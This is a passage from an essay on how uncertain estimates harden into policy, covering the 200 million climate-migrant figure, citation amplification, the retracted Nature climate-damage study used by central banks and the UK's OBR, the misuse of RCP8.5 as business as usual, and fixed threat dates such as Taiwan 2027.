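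Five weeks before the ruling, the *Exxon Valdez* had spilled over ten million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska and overwhelmed the contingency plan. Exxon's defence that some nine thousand tanker passages had gone safely before is weak, because if every passage carried a 1-in-9,000 risk, the chance of at least one such accident in 9,000 passages would be about 63%. The 1978 rule was therefore right to ask for a probability, and an agency should state it for the whole life of a port, not for a single voyage. The replacement text lasted until 2025, when the council withdrew all of its regulations under the act.

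### Two hundred million climate migrants

No law required anyone to use the best-known estimate of climate migration, which came from the British environmental scientist Norman Myers. In *Environmental Refugees in a Globally Warmed World* (1993), he estimated that climate change might displace 150 million people by 2050. He and Jennifer Kent raised the estimate in *Environmental Exodus* (1995). They expected rising seas and coastal floods to displace 162 million people, and drought and other damage to farming to displace another 50 million. Myers later gave the total of 212 million as 200 million.

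He identified regions that were likely to flood or dry out, took projections of how many people would live there, and added them up. The number of migrants from such regions is

M = Σ Pᵢ × mᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the number of people in danger zone i and mᵢ is the share of them who leave. Demographers could supply the first quantity. Nobody had good data on the second, and Myers's critics objected that he had in effect set it to one. If only a tenth of the people at risk moved away, the same zones would produce about 20 million migrants.

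Myers acknowledged that the estimate was rough. He told Oli Brown, who wrote *Migration and Climate Change* (2008) for the International Organization for Migration, that he had used the best available data but had needed "heroic extrapolations".

In October 2006 the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change for the UK Treasury, warned that 150 to 200 million people might be permanently displaced by mid-century. It took the estimate from Myers and Kent, acknowledging that nobody had rigorously tested it but judging it consistent with the review's other evidence. By 2009 the popularity of the 200 million figure had become a reason for quoting it. The International Organization for Migration described it as the most widely cited estimate, and the UN Population Fund included it in its *State of World Population* report.

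In 1995, Myers and Kent estimated that there were at least 25 million environmental refugees and thought the total might double by 2010. In October 2005, the United Nations University announced that there could be 50 million by 2010, and a map on a UN Environment Programme website showed the same number. The programme removed the map in April 2011, after journalists pointed out that several of the places on it had gained population.

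Later in 2011 the Government Office for Science, another part of the British government, rejected the approach that the Stern Review had relied on. Its Foresight report, *Migration and Global Environmental Change*, objected to treating everyone in a danger zone as a future migrant. People move for work, safety and family, and drought affects migration through those motives, so officials cannot count "climate migrants" as a separate group. The poorest may be unable to leave at all. Other people move into danger zones. The report estimated that by 2060 the floodplains of African and Asian cities might hold between 114 and 192 million more people than in 2000. Myers's method would count many of these new arrivals as migrants leaving the floodplains.

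François Gemenne reached a similar conclusion in *Why the Numbers Don't Add Up* (2011), a review of the published estimates. He found that there was no agreed definition of who counted as displaced, and that totals mixed people who flee a flood for a month with people who leave for good. He also thought the large numbers had remained in use partly because they drew attention to the problem.

In 2021 the World Bank's second *Groundswell* report estimated that between 44 and 216 million people could move within their own countries by 2050 because of slow changes in climate. The upper figure is close to Myers's but does not confirm his estimate. The bank modelled how people respond to changes in water, crops and sea level, covered only internal moves in six regions, and reached 216 million only in its most pessimistic scenario.

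### How citations multiply without new data

In 2009, the 200 million figure appeared in several official reports, but these led back to the same calculation and so offered less support than their number suggested. The neurologist Steven Greenberg measured this effect in *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority*, published in the *BMJ* that year. He examined the claim that β-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and injures the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. He collected the papers that addressed the claim, noted whether each citation supported or questioned it, and mapped how the papers cited one another.

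The network contained 242 papers and 675 citations. Greenberg counted 220,553 citation paths supporting the claim, where a path is a chain of citations leading from one paper through others to an original source. Of the 214 citations to early papers with experimental data, 94% went to four papers whose data supported the claim, and 6% went to six whose data weakened or contradicted it.

A few citations can create many paths to the same data. Suppose one paper reports an experiment, and ten review articles follow, each citing the experiment and every earlier review. The first review has one path to the data. The second has two, one direct and one through the first review. The third has four, and the number doubles with each further review. Together the ten reviews contain 55 citations and 1,023 paths, all leading to the same experiment.

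Greenberg distinguished this amplification from citation bias, in which authors don't cite papers that contradict their claim, and from what he called invention, in which a hypothesis comes to be cited as fact because each author states it a little more firmly than the last. He also obtained grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health under the Freedom of Information Act and found the same distortions, sometimes in the passages justifying the funding request.

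One claim about a muscle disease cannot show how common this pattern is in government, but the 200 million figure has a partly similar history. It also came from a single calculation, and later documents added no data. As with the medical claim, the remedy is to trace the sources. A planner who finds a figure in five reports should check how many separate calculations those reports rely on.

### A damage estimate for central banks

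Readers can look up a source that an agency cites, but when the agency takes results from a shared model, the original paper may be two or three steps away.

*The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), published in *Nature* on 17 April 2024, estimated that average income worldwide would be about 19% lower by mid-century than it would have been without further climate change, whatever happened to emissions in the meantime. The loss is measured against a hypothetical future in which incomes are higher, so people could still be better off than today. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany, where all three researchers worked, announced the result in a press release whose headline described the world economy as "already committed" to the loss.

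The estimate rests on a damage function, which is an equation that converts changes in the climate into changes in economic output. Earlier studies had mostly compared countries. Kotz and colleagues used more than 1,600 regions within countries, and looked at rainfall and day-to-day swings in temperature as well as the annual average. For each climate variable C, their equation has roughly this form:

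growth in region r in year t = Σ (a_L + b_L × M_r) × ΔC(r, t − L) + controls + error

ΔC is the change in C from one year to the next, and L is a delay, which runs from zero to ten years in the largest version of the model. M_r is a feature of the region, such as its usual temperature, so the same warming can do more harm in a hot place than in a cool one. The coefficients a and b come from a statistical fit to past data, and the future values of C come from climate models.

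The estimated loss of income depends heavily on how long warming continues to slow growth. Suppose that one degree of lasting warming lowers growth by half a percentage point a year. If the effect ends after one year, income stays 0.5% below its old path. If it lasts for ten years, the gap grows to about 5% and stays there. If it never ends, income is 22% lower after 50 years. Kotz and colleagues allowed the effect to continue for some years and then stop.

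The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that its members use to test banks. It put the new damage function into Phase V of its long-term scenarios in November 2024, less than seven months after the paper appeared. The NGFS (2025) later explained that the function covered more kinds of weather than its predecessor and that its treatment of delays fell between assuming brief damage and assuming permanent damage. The NGFS had published the function's known limitations, such as leaving out sea-level rise, tipping points and future adaptation. It also states that its scenarios are not forecasts.

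In *Too Big to Fail*, a blog post critical of the NGFS, Pielke quotes an earlier objection by Hopper that, with no academic agreement on damage functions, it was unclear why the NGFS would adopt a single paper's results. Hopper says he sent his criticisms of the paper to its lead author and to *Nature* and never got a reply.

### The UK's climate costs

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that assesses the UK's public finances, used Phase V of the NGFS scenarios in *Fiscal risks and sustainability*, published on 8 July 2025. It estimated that if the world keeps its current policies and warms by just under 3°C by 2100, UK output would be 7.8% below a no-climate-change baseline by 2073–74. A year earlier, using the previous version of the scenarios, the OBR's estimate of the loss was 3 percentage points smaller.

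The OBR's estimate of lost output therefore rested on the retracted paper, by way of the NGFS. In the text, the OBR attributes the loss to "NGFS Phase V". It cites Kotz and colleagues in a note to a box about risks, on the omission of sea-level rise.

The OBR converted lost output into borrowing by assuming that tax receipts fall in proportion to GDP while public spending falls only half as fast. If a government spends half of GDP and GDP drops by 7.8%, spending drops by 3.9% and becomes about 52% of the smaller economy. The gap between spending and tax widens by about 2% of GDP, which matches the OBR's figure. Interest on the extra debt adds to the borrowing. In the OBR's projection, climate damage raises public debt by 56% of GDP by 2073–74, 23 percentage points more than in the 2024 report. All 23 points followed from the new damage function. The OBR traced 6 to weaker public finances,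 6 to interest, and 11 to dividing the debt by a smaller GDP.

Other parts of the OBR's climate analysis did not depend on the paper. The direct costs of floods and heatwaves came from a government risk assessment, and the costs of reaching net zero emissions came mainly from the Climate Change Committee, the UK's statutory adviser.

The OBR checked the NGFS numbers against estimates by Nath and colleagues, by Bilal and Känzig, and by Howard and Sylvan, and judged them to be in line with the range. The table adds two others. *Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature* also accounts for rainfall and temperature swings. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* describes DICE-2023, a long-established model of the climate and the economy, and reports what a synthesis of earlier studies implies before the model's other components are added.

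| Estimate | Loss of global GDP at about 3°C | Year of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Literature synthesis in DICE-2023 | 1.6% | not tied to a year |
| Howard and Sylvan (2021) | 9% | 2075 |
| *Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature* | 10% | not tied to a year |
| Bilal and Känzig (2024) | 12% | not given |
| Nath and colleagues (2025), lasting but temporary effect on growth | 12% | 2099 |
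| Nath and colleagues (2025), permanent effect on growth | 27% | 2099 |
| NGFS Phase V (2024) | 16% | 2050 |

The percentages overlap, but the NGFS figure is larger than most of the others and applies to a date decades earlier, so "in line with the range" overstated their agreement.

The OBR warned of great uncertainty and thought the true costs were more likely to be higher than lower, for sensible reasons including tipping points, disrupted trade and migration. It listed faster emissions cuts, new technology and better adaptation as reasons the damage might be lower, but not a mistake in the underlying data.

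News reports kept the condition about warming but named a different source, the OBR. According to Carbon Brief, Reuters ran the headline "Global 3C warming would hurt UK economy much more than previously predicted, OBR says." Carbon Brief itself reported the loss as 8%, which was 60% higher than the previous year's estimate.

### What the critics found

*Nature* published the first formal critique on 6 August 2025, four weeks after the OBR's report. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang had found the trouble with a standard check. As the Daily Herald reported, they removed one country at a time from the data and recalculated. Every other removal barely changed the result, but without Uzbekistan it changed dramatically. Hsiang's figures, which The Daily Signal's *Turns Out Major Climate Study Peddled by Media Relied on Bunk Data* took from the *Washington Post*, were a fall from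 19% to 6% for 2050 and from 62% to 23% for 2100. The 62% belonged to RCP8.5, the very high emissions pathway. (The Daily Signal is a conservative outlet hostile to climate policy, as its title suggests.)

PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains the error. Someone had mistakenly converted Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999 at market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from the national statistics agency. Where the two series met, the data showed a huge jump in output that never happened, and the equation was fitted as though the weather had caused it.

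In the second critique, Schötz (2025, *Matters Arising*) questioned how much information the regions contained. The residuals, the parts of each region's growth that the equation leaves unexplained, had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. This is unsurprising, since a national recession hits most regions at once, but the original paper's calculation of uncertainty had treated the regions as independent.

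A simple formula gives a sense of the loss. When n observations all have correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. The data have about 20 regions per country. With a correlation of 0.65, those 20 are worth about 1.5. The formula applies to averages and not exactly to the coefficients of this equation, so Schötz recalculated the uncertainty directly by keeping correlated observations together. In the original paper, the damage under high and low emissions became statistically distinguishable in 2049. After the correction this did not happen before 2100, and annual average temperature no longer had a significant effect at any delay.

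Schötz concluded that the study does not provide the robust evidence that climate policy needs, but he did not claim that climate damage is zero. An estimate can be too uncertain to rule out either no effect or a large one.

Kotz and colleagues accepted both problems and posted a revised analysis on the day of the first critique. They corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth rates that spanned two data sources, added another control for long-run trends, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) put the mid-century loss at 17%, down from 19%, and at $32 trillion a year, down from $38 trillion. The likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. PIK presented the revision as confirming the core findings.

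Because the revision changed both the data and the model, the small change in the central estimate does not show how much the error alone had mattered. PIK defended the 500 km limit by saying that correlation was very low beyond it, while Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revised version still ignored many strong correlations. Both claims could describe the same data. In Schötz's own table, regions over 1,000 km apart have an average correlation of 0.66 if they share a country and about zero if they don't. Most distant pairs lie in different countries, so an average over all of them hides the strong correlations. The limit therefore suits small countries such as Belgium better than large ones such as the United States or China.

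*Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. By then other publications had cited it 168 times. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) took full responsibility for the oversight and said the team would submit a new version for peer review.

### What the users did next

The NGFS put a disclaimer on its website in August 2025. On the day the paper was retracted, it told users to keep this in mind when applying Phase V and promised a new method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. It also set up an independent scientific advisory committee. Its short-term scenarios, and results that cover only the shift away from fossil fuels, had never used the paper. Pielke complained in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* that the network had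 left the flawed function in place. He is right about the Phase V damage figures, and a bank that uses them unadjusted is still using the retracted equation.

The UK Treasury answered the OBR's report in November 2025, after the critiques and just before the retraction. Its *Government Response to the 2025 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025) has two paragraphs specifically on climate change, about emissions plans and adaptation, and neither mentions the 7.8% damage estimate or the criticism of it. It also announces a tax on electric vehicles, but the tax is meant to replace lost fuel duty, which is a cost of net zero and not of climate damage. Nothing in the document indicates that the government changed a tax or a spending plan because of the damage estimate.

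The OBR published its next report, *Fiscal risks and sustainability*, on 7 July 2026. The report dealt with long-term pressures on tax and spending. Its executive summary includes public investment in net zero and the loss of fuel duty, but gives no figure for climate damage. The web edition of the 2025 report still showed 7.8% after the 2026 report came out.

In the United States, a Congressional Budget Office report of December 2024 had also cited the paper, according to The Daily Signal. An agency relies on a study much less when it cites it as one illustration of a risk than when it builds the study's equation into a model, which must be run again if the equation is removed.

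### Why agencies share inputs anyway

Few of the 147 NGFS members could afford to build their own climate model, economic model and damage function, so having every agency make its own estimates is not a practical response to this episode. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that the dispute over the true damage figure does not remove the threat, and supervisors still need some figure to test banks against.

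Common inputs also make results comparable. If two supervisors give their banks the same climate scenario and one group's projected losses are twice the other's, the difference reflects the banks' loans and modelling. With different scenarios, it would be unclear how much of the difference came from the scenarios themselves. The UK government gives its departments a common set of AI scenarios for a similar reason.

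Agencies that share an estimate all make the same error, so averaging their figures doesn't reduce it. If ten agencies instead produced independent estimates with equally large errors, the average would have an error about a third as large. But separate estimates would seldom be independent, since the agencies would draw on much the same weather and output records. If their errors had a correlation of 0.65, the figure Schötz found for regions, averaging ten estimates would reduce the error by only 17%.

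People are also more likely to check a widely used estimate. Kotz and colleagues had published their data and code, which Schötz used for his recalculation. An in-house figure at a single central bank might have contained the same error for years without anyone outside noticing. But the first formal critique took almost sixteen months, and the NGFS had needed less than seven to build the equation into its scenarios.

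The NGFS could supply two or three damage functions with the same set of scenarios and keep most of the benefit of standardization, since every supervisor would still work from identical inputs. A bank would also see how much of its estimated loss came from the climate and how much from the choice of damage function. For 3°C of warming, published damage functions give losses ranging from 1.6% to 27% of world output.

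## How a high-end scenario comes to be read as the expected future

An estimate of climate damage depends on both the assumed warming and the damage function. The largest projected loss in the retracted *Nature* paper came from RCP8.5, a very high emissions pathway that its developers presented in 2011 as a high case. Many later users called it "business as usual", which readers took to mean what would happen unless governments acted.

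### What the 8.5 measures

Climate models take too much computing time to run on hundreds of guesses about future emissions, so modelling groups agree on a few. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) presented four pathways, named RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5.

The numbers are not temperatures. They give the radiative forcing in 2100, which is the change since pre-industrial times in the balance between the energy that the Earth receives and the energy that it loses, in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide, a standard approximation is

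F = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀),

where C is the concentration in the air and C₀ the pre-industrial one. Each doubling adds about 3.7 watts, so 8.5 is equivalent to roughly 2.3 doublings, though methane and other gases supply part of it. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, estimated that RCP8.5 would warm the world by 4.3°C by the last two decades of the century, with a likely range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C.

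The selection began with 324 published scenarios, of which 37 met the technical requirements. The organisers wanted the four pathways to cover the whole range in the literature and to lie about 2 watts apart, so that climate models would produce clearly different results. They chose an even number to avoid an obvious middle scenario.

RCP8.5 ended up near the 90th percentile of published baseline scenarios, which assume no climate policy. The percentile shows where RCP8.5 ranks among those scenarios, but it is easy to misread as a 1-in-10 chance. If one team had published 50 more coal-heavy model runs, RCP8.5 would have had a lower percentile even though nothing in the world had changed. The ranking also leaves out every future in which governments adopt climate policy. Experts in one survey gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among futures without climate policy. If the chance of a century without climate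 policy were 20%, the overall chance of RCP8.5 would be 1%.

### Twelve billion people and ten times the coal

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a world of 12 billion people in 2100, with slow technical progress and average incomes of about $20,000. Energy use nearly triples, coal use rises almost tenfold, and annual greenhouse gas emissions triple to the equivalent of about 120 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

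Emissions from energy are the product of population, income per person, energy used per dollar of income, and emissions per unit of energy, so high values compound. A population of 12 billion instead of 9 billion raises the product by a third. Riahi and colleagues also assumed that energy use per dollar would fall by 0.5% a year, half the average rate from 1940 to 2000. After a century, each dollar of income would use about 65% more energy than if the historical rate had continued. Together, the two assumptions multiply emissions by about 2.2, before accounting for how much of the energy comes from coal. The scenario's low incomes reduce emissions, so not every input is set to its maximum.

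Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on the four pathways, later explained that only particular combinations of assumptions could reach 8.5 watts, while many combinations led to between 6 and 7.

The coal assumption looked less strange in 2011 than it does now. In the previous decade, global carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30% and coal use by nearly 50%, while cleaner energy was still expensive in most countries.

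### How the word "high" dropped out

Riahi and colleagues described RCP8.5 as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning that its emissions were high even among scenarios without climate policy. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, found that hundreds of later papers called it "business as usual" and left out "high-emission". Riahi told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

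The four new pathways had no middle scenario, but people still looked for an expected one, and the make-up of the set encouraged them to choose RCP8.5. All the scenarios in earlier sets had assumed no climate policy, so users could see how widely such futures varied. In the new set, only RCP8.5 came from a model run without climate policy. A climate modeller looking for a no-policy world therefore had one candidate, even though most no-policy scenarios in the literature had emissions closer to those of RCP6.0.

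The schedule made the misunderstanding worse. Climate modellers were supposed to start work on the pathways while energy modellers wrote matching accounts of population, growth and technology. Those accounts arrived in 2017, about five years late. Until then, climate modellers had the concentrations without a consistent set of assumptions to judge them by. Richard Moss and colleagues, who set out the plan in 2010, had warned that RCP8.5 could not serve as the no-policy reference for the other three pathways, because each came from different social and technical assumptions. Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Norway, told Hausfather that very few modellers on either side still understood why the pathways existed. This is uncertainty absorption between two research fields, because the numbers passed from one to the other without most of the warnings.

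Officials also needed a baseline. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, trace this need to cost-benefit analysis, which President Reagan required for US federal regulations in 1981. The benefit of a climate policy is the damage expected without it minus the damage expected with it. Suppose the damage is 10 in a high no-policy scenario, 6 in a typical one and 3 with the policy. The benefit is 3 against the typical baseline and 7 against the high one. An analyst who picks the high scenario because it is labeled "no policy" more than doubles the policy's calculated benefit.

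The IPCC and researchers shared responsibility for the pathways. The IPCC asked for new scenarios, and its 2007 expert meeting helped to settle the four levels, but it left the development to researchers. Pielke and Ritchie still put much of the blame on the IPCC, which they say selected the pathways and labelled RCP8.5 as the only business-as-usual case. By 2022 an IPCC report, which Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5* quotes, stated that high-end scenarios were not typical business-as-usual projections and that people should not present them as such.

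Climate modellers had a good reason to keep using RCP8.5, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. Pielke and Ritchie searched Google Scholar and found almost 7,200 papers from January 2020 to mid-June 2021 that used the pathway. Their count includes papers that used RCP8.5 as an extreme and described it correctly, so it doesn't measure misuse.

SSP5-8.5, published in 2017 as the successor to RCP8.5, kept the same level of forcing but changed the social and economic assumptions. In the new scenario, world population peaks around 2050 and returns to its present level by 2100, while incomes grow very fast. Of the five new storylines, only this one could produce enough emissions to reach that forcing. Keeping the forcing level allowed climate modellers to compare their new results with their old ones, but "8.5" now referred to two different accounts of how people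 would live.

### RCP8.5 in two national assessments

The US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment, completed in 2018, compared the effects of climate change under RCP8.5 and RCP4.5, which it called the "higher" and "lower" scenarios. Those names are accurate, but readers go wrong when they treat the difference between the two as the benefit of climate policy, because that assumes RCP8.5 is what would happen without the policy.

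The assumed world population in 2100 is just under 9 billion in RCP4.5 and 12 billion in RCP8.5. Emissions in RCP8.5 are about 10 tonnes per person a year, so 3 billion fewer people would cut the total by 30 billion tonnes, or a quarter, without any climate policy. Analysts can use the same US population forecast for both scenarios when they estimate damage, but the emissions that caused the warming still come from different world populations. Moss and colleagues had advised against comparing the scenarios this way.

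In 2023, the Royal Netherlands Meteorological Institute (KNMI) used SSP5-8.5 as the upper bound of its national climate scenarios and a scenario with very low emissions as the lower bound. Its previous sets dated from 2006 and 2014, so the new one may guide Dutch planning into the early 2030s. *Thou Shalt Use RCP8.5* (Pielke, 2023), a hostile commentary, quotes KNMI's reasons. The institute called SSP5-8.5 a benchmark for a world without any mitigation, acknowledged that many countries had already taken measures, and thought the scenario useful for precautionary risk analysis. It also wanted a wide gap between its two scenarios to emphasise the consequences of international climate policy.

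An engineer who must protect land below sea level has good reason to examine an extreme case. But measuring the benefit of further mitigation against a world without any mitigation overstates that benefit, because it also counts the effects of policies that countries have already adopted. KNMI did add a medium scenario at users' request, but according to Pielke, the institute told *De Telegraaf* that it did not want people to take that scenario as a prediction. The designers of the original four pathways had left out a middle case for much the same reason.

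As an alternative, Pielke argues that a plausible upper bound under current policies lies below SSP2-4.5, a medium scenario that leads to about 2.7°C of warming. But an upper bound for planning has to allow for governments abandoning those policies.

### The argument over plausibility

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi raised the main objection in 2017. RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in global coal use by the end of the century, which they considered exceptionally unlikely. Critics give different multiples, partly because they start from different years. Hausfather's figure is 6.5 times the 2019 level, which roughly agrees with the original tenfold increase after adjusting for growth in coal use since 2000.

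In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called the world of RCP8.5 "increasingly implausible with every passing year". They recommended that researchers either stop using the scenario or label it an unlikely worst case, and warned that overstating extreme outcomes can make cutting emissions look harder than it is. Estimates of its likelihood still varied widely. One study, co-written by the economist William Nordhaus, put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by the end of the century at 35%.

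Pielke and Ritchie made the harshest criticism, calling the continued misuse of the scenarios one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity. They compared it to the use of a misidentified line of skin cancer cells in almost 900 papers on breast cancer. The comparison fits only the papers that presented RCP8.5 as the expected future. Other papers that used RCP8.5 are still useful for understanding a very warm world, whereas researchers can learn little about breast cancer from the wrong cells.

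Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in 2020 by arguing that it matched cumulative emissions up to then better than the other pathways did. But cumulative totals are slow to reflect a change in the trend of annual emissions. Suppose a scenario and the real world both emit 40 billion tonnes a year for ten years. For the next ten, the scenario's emissions rise by 1 billion tonnes each year while real emissions stay flat. By the end, real annual emissions are 20% below the scenario's, but the 20-year total is only 6% below. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, report that actual emissions followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and have since been closer to RCP4.5.

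The argument from carbon feedbacks is better. Warming releases carbon from sources such as thawing permafrost and forest fires, so moderate human emissions could produce more warming than energy modellers assume. When researchers used climate models to calculate concentrations from the emissions behind RCP8.5, the forcing averaged 8.75 watts per square metre instead of 8.5. An extra quarter of a watt would not raise a typical no-policy scenario of 6 to 7 watts to 8.5. But those models represented permafrost poorly, and the climate may also respond more strongly to a given forcing than central estimates indicate.

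Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually*, a defence by an American advocacy group, adds that global averages hide local extremes. Researchers can afford to produce detailed regional projections for only a few model runs, and a high-emissions run may show the heat or rainfall that one region could suffer even if the world as a whole warms less. The group therefore recommends RCP8.5 as a stress test for expensive infrastructure. (It is wrong to add that the pathways cover only fossil fuel emissions. About a quarter of the growth in emissions in RCP8.5 comes mainly from fertiliser, livestock and other farming.)

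A stress test can show that a bridge would fail at 4.4°C of warming, but not whether strengthening it is worth the money. An engineer can run the test without believing that coal use will rise tenfold. The critics' objection to the emissions is therefore compatible with the defenders' concern about the temperature, provided that whoever publishes the result states whether it relies on the emissions or the temperature.

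### The scenarios of 2026

The climate modelling community replaced the whole set of scenarios in April 2026. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven scenarios for the next round of climate model runs.

| Scenario | Main assumption or aim |
|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policies, and emissions are as high as the designers consider plausible |
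| High-to-Low | Emissions roughly follow High until the second half of the century, then fall to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Medium | The policies of 2025 continue unchanged |
| Medium-to-Low | Emissions follow Medium until 2040, then decline gradually to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Low | Warming is likely to stay below 2°C but does not return to 1.5°C this century |
| Very Low | Warming exceeds 1.5°C by as little as is plausible and returns to it by 2100 |
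| Low-to-Negative | Warming exceeds 1.5°C by more, and net removal of greenhouse gases then brings it back by 2100 |

Van Vuuren and colleagues judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emission trends. At the top of the new scenario range, annual emissions in 2100 are about a third higher than today's. McSweeney and colleagues put the resulting warming at about 3.3°C, with a range of 2.5°C to 4.4°C. The European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026) gives 3.5°C, and the IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from the consortium of scenario modellers, notes that warming could still exceed 4°C. The 4.4°C at the top of McSweeney and colleagues' range equals the IPCC's best estimate for SSP5-8.5, so planners who prepared for that much warming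 prepared for an outcome that remains possible, though less likely.

The designers call plausibility a subjective judgement and attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They expect people to consider High less likely than the middle scenarios, because it requires some assumptions at the edge of what is plausible. They explicitly say High should not be read as business as usual or as the no-policy reference for the other scenarios. They offer Medium for comparisons with new policies, but warn that it isn't the most likely future either. Users who need a baseline now have one near the centre of the range, which the 2011 set lacked.

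The new design also answers part of the defenders' case. Most of the climate models will now start from emissions and calculate concentrations themselves, so carbon feedbacks will appear in the results instead of serving as a reason to choose higher emissions. Readers could easily miss that the energy modellers assumed climate change does no damage to the economy or to farming. This assumption matters most in the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest.

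The European Commission took the change as a sign that the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, was working. Chris Smith, one of the scientists who designed the new set, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 had been plausible in 2010 and that the world had since moved emissions onto a lower path. Policy deserves some of the credit, along with cheaper solar and wind power. But policy shouldn't be credited with the whole degree between 4.3°C and 3.3°C, because both figures describe high cases, and van Vuuren maintains that RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome.

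### RCP8.5 in American politics

In May 2025 a White House executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, cited RCP8.5 as an example of federal agencies using science misleadingly. It described RCP8.5 as a worst-case scenario that relied on burning more coal than the estimated recoverable reserves, and noted scientists' warnings that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading". Hausfather and Peters had made much the same point. However, the order objected to agencies using RCP8.5 to assess the effects of a "higher" warming scenario, which is the purpose of a high scenario, and the agencies had labelled it as one.

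On 16 May 2026, President Trump welcomed the end of RCP8.5 in a post on his social network and claimed that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues take this committee to be the IPCC and point out that it had made no such admission. The new scenarios came from a research group under the World Climate Research Programme, which treated the IPCC's comments like those of any other reviewer. The *New York Post* and other outlets repeated the claim that the IPCC had changed its scenarios.

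Trump's other error was to treat RCP8.5 as a failed forecast. It was a projection that assumed rising coal use, slow technical progress and no climate policy, and the world has not followed that path. Like the researchers who called RCP8.5 business as usual, Trump mistook a high-end scenario for the expected future, and he then concluded that this future had been cancelled.

The revision also removed the most optimistic scenarios, since warming in the lowest of the new ones peaks at about 1.7°C. Van Vuuren estimates that the world is on course for 2.5°C to 3°C of warming, an estimate that never depended on RCP8.5.

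## How dates and figures become fixed in budgets and standards

Climate modellers could drop RCP8.5 by agreeing on new scenarios, because finishing one model run did not commit them to another. Governments find it harder to drop a figure once they have ordered missiles or designed a sea wall around it. American and Taiwanese forces have spent years preparing for 2027, when China might be able to take Taiwan, and Germany's forces are preparing for a possible Russian attack on NATO in 2029. California asked the builders of its most critical coastal projects to consider a sea-level rise of about 10 feet by 2100. The state has since withdrawn that figure, but both military dates remain in use.

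### What makes a figure costly to change

Buyers need a single number, even when a forecast gives a range. Analysts can tell a defence ministry that a threat may arise between 2029 and 2032, but a contract for air-defence missiles must specify a delivery date. Similarly, a builder needs one height for a sea wall, and lawmakers must set the amount of computing power at which a statute applies to an AI model.

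Officials can also have personal reasons to keep a figure high. The official who signs the order for 1,384 hospital beds may fear an inquiry into missing beds far more than a complaint about empty ones. If she treats a missing bed as 99 times as bad as an empty one, when the public considers it 9 times as bad, she will order 1,698 beds, and the public's average loss will rise from about 526 units to about 708.

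Politicians don't always have an incentive to prepare for disasters. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Politicians may therefore prepare too little when there is no official figure. An official figure changes the incentive, because anyone who lowers it leaves a signed record that a later inquiry could find.

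Each plan that depends on the figure adds to the cost of changing it. In the bed example, switching to the smaller order of 1,192 once the data improved would reduce the average loss by about 123 units each winter. If amending the building contract, the staffing plan and the ministry's budget costs the equivalent of 200 units, the savings exceed that cost in the second winter. If the building will close after one winter, they don't cover it. Keeping an outdated figure can therefore be justified, but only if somebody has compared the cost of changing it with the loss from keeping it.

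### Taiwan and the year 2027

On 9 March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator Dan Sullivan cited recent Chinese actions, including the border conflict with India and the crackdown in Hong Kong, and asked how they affected Davidson's "timeline" for a conflict over Taiwan. Davidson answered that China had long wanted to supplant American leadership by 2050 and that he worried it would bring that date forward. He called Taiwan "clearly one of their ambitions before then" and said "the threat is manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years."

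Davidson did not mention an invasion, the year 2027 or a probability in this answer. He spoke of China's ambitions just after describing its new ships, aircraft and rockets, so he combined what China wanted with what it might be able to do. Within days the headline of Taipei Times' *China could attack by 2027* had turned six years into a date. (The AI scenario *AI 2027* has the same year in its title, and readers can mistake it for a prediction in the same way.)

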